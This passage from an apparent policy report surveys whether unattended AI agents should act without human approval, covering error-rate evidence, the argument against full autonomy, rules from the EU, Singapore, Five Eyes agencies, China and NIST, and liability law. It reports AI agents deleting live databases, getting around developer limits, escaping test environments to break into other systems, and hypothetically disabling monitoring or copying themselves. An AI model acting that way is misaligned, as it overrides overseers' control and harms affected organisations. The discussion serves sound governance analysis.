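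Many agents will never finish the count. Reviewing 30,000 cases at 100 a day takes 300 days. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and by July was publishing tests of Opus 5, so an operator who wanted the newest model would have had to start the count again. Replaying old cases with the new model is much faster if software can judge the results. But a replay can't fully reproduce how a live system reacts, and the new model may make choices that lead to situations the old one never encountered.

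A low error rate is even harder to demonstrate for rare actions. An agent that deletes one database a week has 52 cases after a year. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on its error rate is still almost 6%, far above the one in 5,300 that would justify removing the reviewer in the earlier example. Taneja and Weber never allow autonomy for 13 of their 33 kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to credentials, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable." A low enough error rate could in theory justify an exception, but few operators will ever collect enough cases to demonstrate that rate.

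### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that no track record would justify the highest level of autonomy. They rank systems by how much control people give the model. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue, and at the highest, it writes and runs new code. They examine how each increase in autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency.

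Greater autonomy increases some benefits, especially how much a system can help, but it also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. The paper's main argument is that at the highest level of autonomy, a system could write code that overrides the limits people have set, leaving nobody able to stop it. The paper finds no clear benefit that requires giving up all human control, and argues for semi-autonomous systems instead. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

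Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints," but their table of levels mentions only creating and executing new code, which Claude Code does every day. By the stricter definition, a programming agent that stays inside its sandbox is not fully autonomous. *Defining AI Agents* could therefore state in September 2026 that no fully autonomous agents were in operation, even though many agents were working for hours without a person. At level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the observer still has an off-switch, so that level may not be what Mitchell and colleagues want to prevent.

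Supporters of graduated autonomy would let an agent's performance determine how much freedom it gets. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think it may be justified where a user's involvement would demonstrably make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment. *Soei* goes further and would let agents release software on their own if they meet strict standards of evidence, but they would automatically lose that right if their results got worse.

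The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that an agent's danger depends on what it can affect as well as on its autonomy. An agent that can only use a calculator could run unsupervised for a year without harming anyone. Having a person approve actions can also create false confidence, as when Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A firm limit on what the agent could do would have protected them better than the right to refuse commands.

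Mitchell and colleagues can reply that automatic demotion works only while people still control the agent. An agent that has disabled its monitoring or copied itself elsewhere can't be relied on to accept a lower level. It would need to escape control only once, and a clean record can't rule out an event that rare. Good performance may even increase the danger because, as they point out, people are more likely to trust a system wrongly when it is usually right. The incidents of 2026 have since strengthened this argument, because models got around limits their developers had set, though mistakes in setting up the tests contributed.

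Graduated autonomy is easier to justify when someone outside the agent can limit and repair the worst harm it could do. For example, banning the refund agent with a daily cap from working alone would achieve little. Mitchell and colleagues have the better argument about agents that could remove their own limits, because an operator who gave such an agent too much autonomy might be unable to reduce it. Their review of research and product marketing doesn't establish how likely that is, but a developer who wants to give an agent that much freedom should have to show that people could still revoke it.

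## What laws and official guidance require

Governments have issued plenty of advice about unattended AI agents but few binding rules. Singapore and the cyber-security agencies of five countries recommend, but do not require, that a person approve risky actions beforehand. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding from December 2027, but it mostly requires that people be able to intervene.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

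Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, mainly because of how they are used. Some are stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Others are built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or similar control. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign this oversight to someone with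 the necessary competence, training and authority.

Only one part of Article 14 explicitly requires approval before an action. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in camera footage, nobody may act on the match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

For other high-risk uses, an unattended run could comply if a capable person can follow it and stop it. A regulator might argue that effective oversight of an irreversible action must happen before the action, because being able to reverse an output doesn't help once, for example, a letter has been read. That argument is reasonable, but no regulator can enforce such a requirement yet.

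The obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published this law on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope. Until then, other EU laws still apply. For example, data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

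### Singapore's four triggers

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator, is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds them or buys them. It accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. Organisations should instead choose checkpoints where a person has to approve, and it suggests four triggers:

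- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

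An operator can build the first, second and fourth triggers into the software as fixed rules about types of action. The third needs a detector that recognises unusual behaviour during the run, and it works only as well as that detector does. The second is very broad if taken literally, because an agent that answers customers' emails would need approval for every reply. The framework presents the triggers as suggestions, so an organisation can decide that routine replies don't need approval.

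IMDA also recommends auditing the people who approve requests. A reviewer who rarely rejects anything, or who answers very quickly, may be approving requests without checking them. But a low rejection rate is weak evidence by itself. If one request in 200 deserves refusal, a perfect reviewer still has a 37% chance of refusing none of the next 200. Planting errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them would reveal more.

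Another recommendation is to refuse an action by default if the approver can't be reached. This matters most for agents that run overnight, when it is tempting to let the work continue.

The framework is voluntary. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, places it among Singapore's non-binding instruments.

### The cyber-security agencies' guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to require human approval before they take high-impact actions. It recommends checkpoints wherever errors would be serious, for instance before system resets, outgoing network traffic or the deletion of critical records.

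Under the guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An operator who relies on the agent to ask for approval when it is unsure would not comply. It is less clear whether an automated check such as Claude Code's auto mode may make this decision. The check is separate from the agent and its designers write the rules, but a model still judges how the rules apply to each action.

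The agencies also write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities", but the agencies give no figures or named examples. If this is right, agents have more reach than other public evidence suggests, and some organisations may already be using them for work that the agencies consider unsuitable.

The guidance isn't legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. A court or insurer might still use it after an accident to judge what a careful company would have done.

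### China's implementation opinions

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an English translation. The opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Under the opinions, users should keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over its autonomous actions.

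The passage doesn't specify which decisions belong in each of the three classes, or what a final say means for an irreversible action. A user who learns about a payment afterwards can object, but can no longer decide whether to make it.

Oversight would also depend on the sector. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where agents may be used and could require registration, testing and product recalls. Oversight in entertainment and office work would rely mostly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. An office agent that pays invoices might well fall under the lighter rules, even though its payments are hard to recover.

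China's policy document on AI agents reads more like instructions to officials than duties for companies. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it guidelines, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level groundwork. Binding rules may follow, since the document supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport.

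### Voluntary standards in the United States

In February, the US standards agency NIST set up its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) to produce voluntary guidelines, support industry-led standards, and research how agents can prove their identity. The work is still under way. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity, appeared in October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December.

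*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, deals most directly with unattended runs. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before restarting. Organisations should also tell affected parties, the government and the public about incidents.

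These practices assume that nobody will approve each step, and focus on finding and stopping problems. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The definition excludes an agent hijacked through prompt injection, though the damage could be just as bad.

Voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice if customers write them into contracts. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work could influence procurement, checks on suppliers and possibly what regulators expect of the companies they supervise.

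### What the Singapore Consensus leaves open

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is a scientific document, not a policy. Its principle of human oversight is that people can't approve every action in a long, complex run, so they should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight can supplement these decisions. If an agent proves reliable, the operator can relax the approval requirements.

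The contributors say a central challenge is keeping human control meaningful as agents become more autonomous. They also say that governance lags behind how operators grant and adjust autonomy, and they want research on how people's oversight changes in real use. Methods for attributing responsibility and pricing insurance are still at an early stage. The principles don't address agents that work exactly as built but effectively pursue misaligned goals.

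### Testing the rules on unattended agents

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is a useful test case because nobody approved it and nobody noticed it for ten weeks. The table does not account for where this happened or which laws and guidance were in force.

| Instrument | Binding? | Would a person have had to approve the tip? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | No, because the use isn't high-risk |
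| IMDA's framework | No | Yes, if the operator adopted the trigger for sending communications |
| Australian Signals Directorate's guidance | No | Probably, as a high-impact action or as outgoing network traffic |
| China's opinions | Not in detail | Unclear, because the classes of decision are undefined |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | No | No, but monitoring might have found it sooner |

Rules based on categories of use fit general-purpose agents badly. The agents that deleted live databases at Replit and PocketOS were writing software, which isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 would not have covered them.

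An agent can also become high-risk through routine use. Suppose a company buys an agent for office work, and a manager asks it to rank 200 job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, and a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can take on the duties of a provider, including those in Article 14. The law therefore at least partly covers this case, but it may place the duties on a company that can't redesign the agent and doesn't realise that its use has become high-risk.

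Rules about approval have a different weakness, because a company can comply by appointing someone who clicks "approve" without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. Article 14 requires competence and awareness of automation bias to prevent this. But neither Article 14 nor the cyber-security agencies' guidance sets a minimum share of errors a reviewer must catch or a maximum number of requests per reviewer. Without such figures, a regulator would find it hard to show that an approver wasn't really reviewing requests.

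The power to intervene can be nominal too. A stop button would hardly have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds.

### Who answers for an action nobody reviewed

An agent can't pay damages, so an injured person has to seek compensation from the company that deployed it, the developer or the user. The deployer is usually the most obvious choice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a customer who had been told by the airline's website chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

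Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong statement rather than an action such as a payment. But the same reasoning would naturally apply to an agent that sends customers a false notice. A company that chooses to let software deal with the public can't easily escape liability by arguing that no employee checked the result. IMDA takes the same view of accountability, and also advises deployers to specify each supplier's responsibilities in their contracts. Because the Canadian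 case depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care, a deployer with good checkpoints and tested limits would have a better defence than Air Canada had.

Claims against developers become easier in the EU this month. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

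The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses. Someone whose AI agent deleted their family photographs might therefore have a claim, but PocketOS could not use the directive to recover the cost of losing its business data.

It is also unclear when a single bad decision makes an agent defective. The test is whether the product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect an agent never to make a mistake. A developer might point out that its instructions recommended human review and that the deployer switched it off, which would help if it showed that the product was safe when used as intended. But if the product was defective, the deployer's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the victim, though the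 developer may be able to recover some of the money from the deployer.

The person who typed the request is often an employee, and the employer is usually liable for harm done in the course of the job. Someone who runs an agent on a personal computer is both user and deployer, and has no employer to share the liability. Claims based on carelessness still depend heavily on national law, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

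### The reported EU investigations

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The investigations would concern agents that got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Article 14 of the AI Act is unlikely to matter, since its obligations don't apply yet and these tests weren't a listed high-risk use. The Commission's current powers concern general-purpose models. Since August, it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

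It is disputed whether the AI Act covers these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the tests. The exemption would be harder to apply to a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and these tests were supposed to stay inside one. An agent that escapes by accident may therefore fall under the exemption even though it has real victims. Laws on computer intrusion and negligence might still apply, but the AI Act would then impose few requirements on some of the longest unattended runs, in which developers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards.
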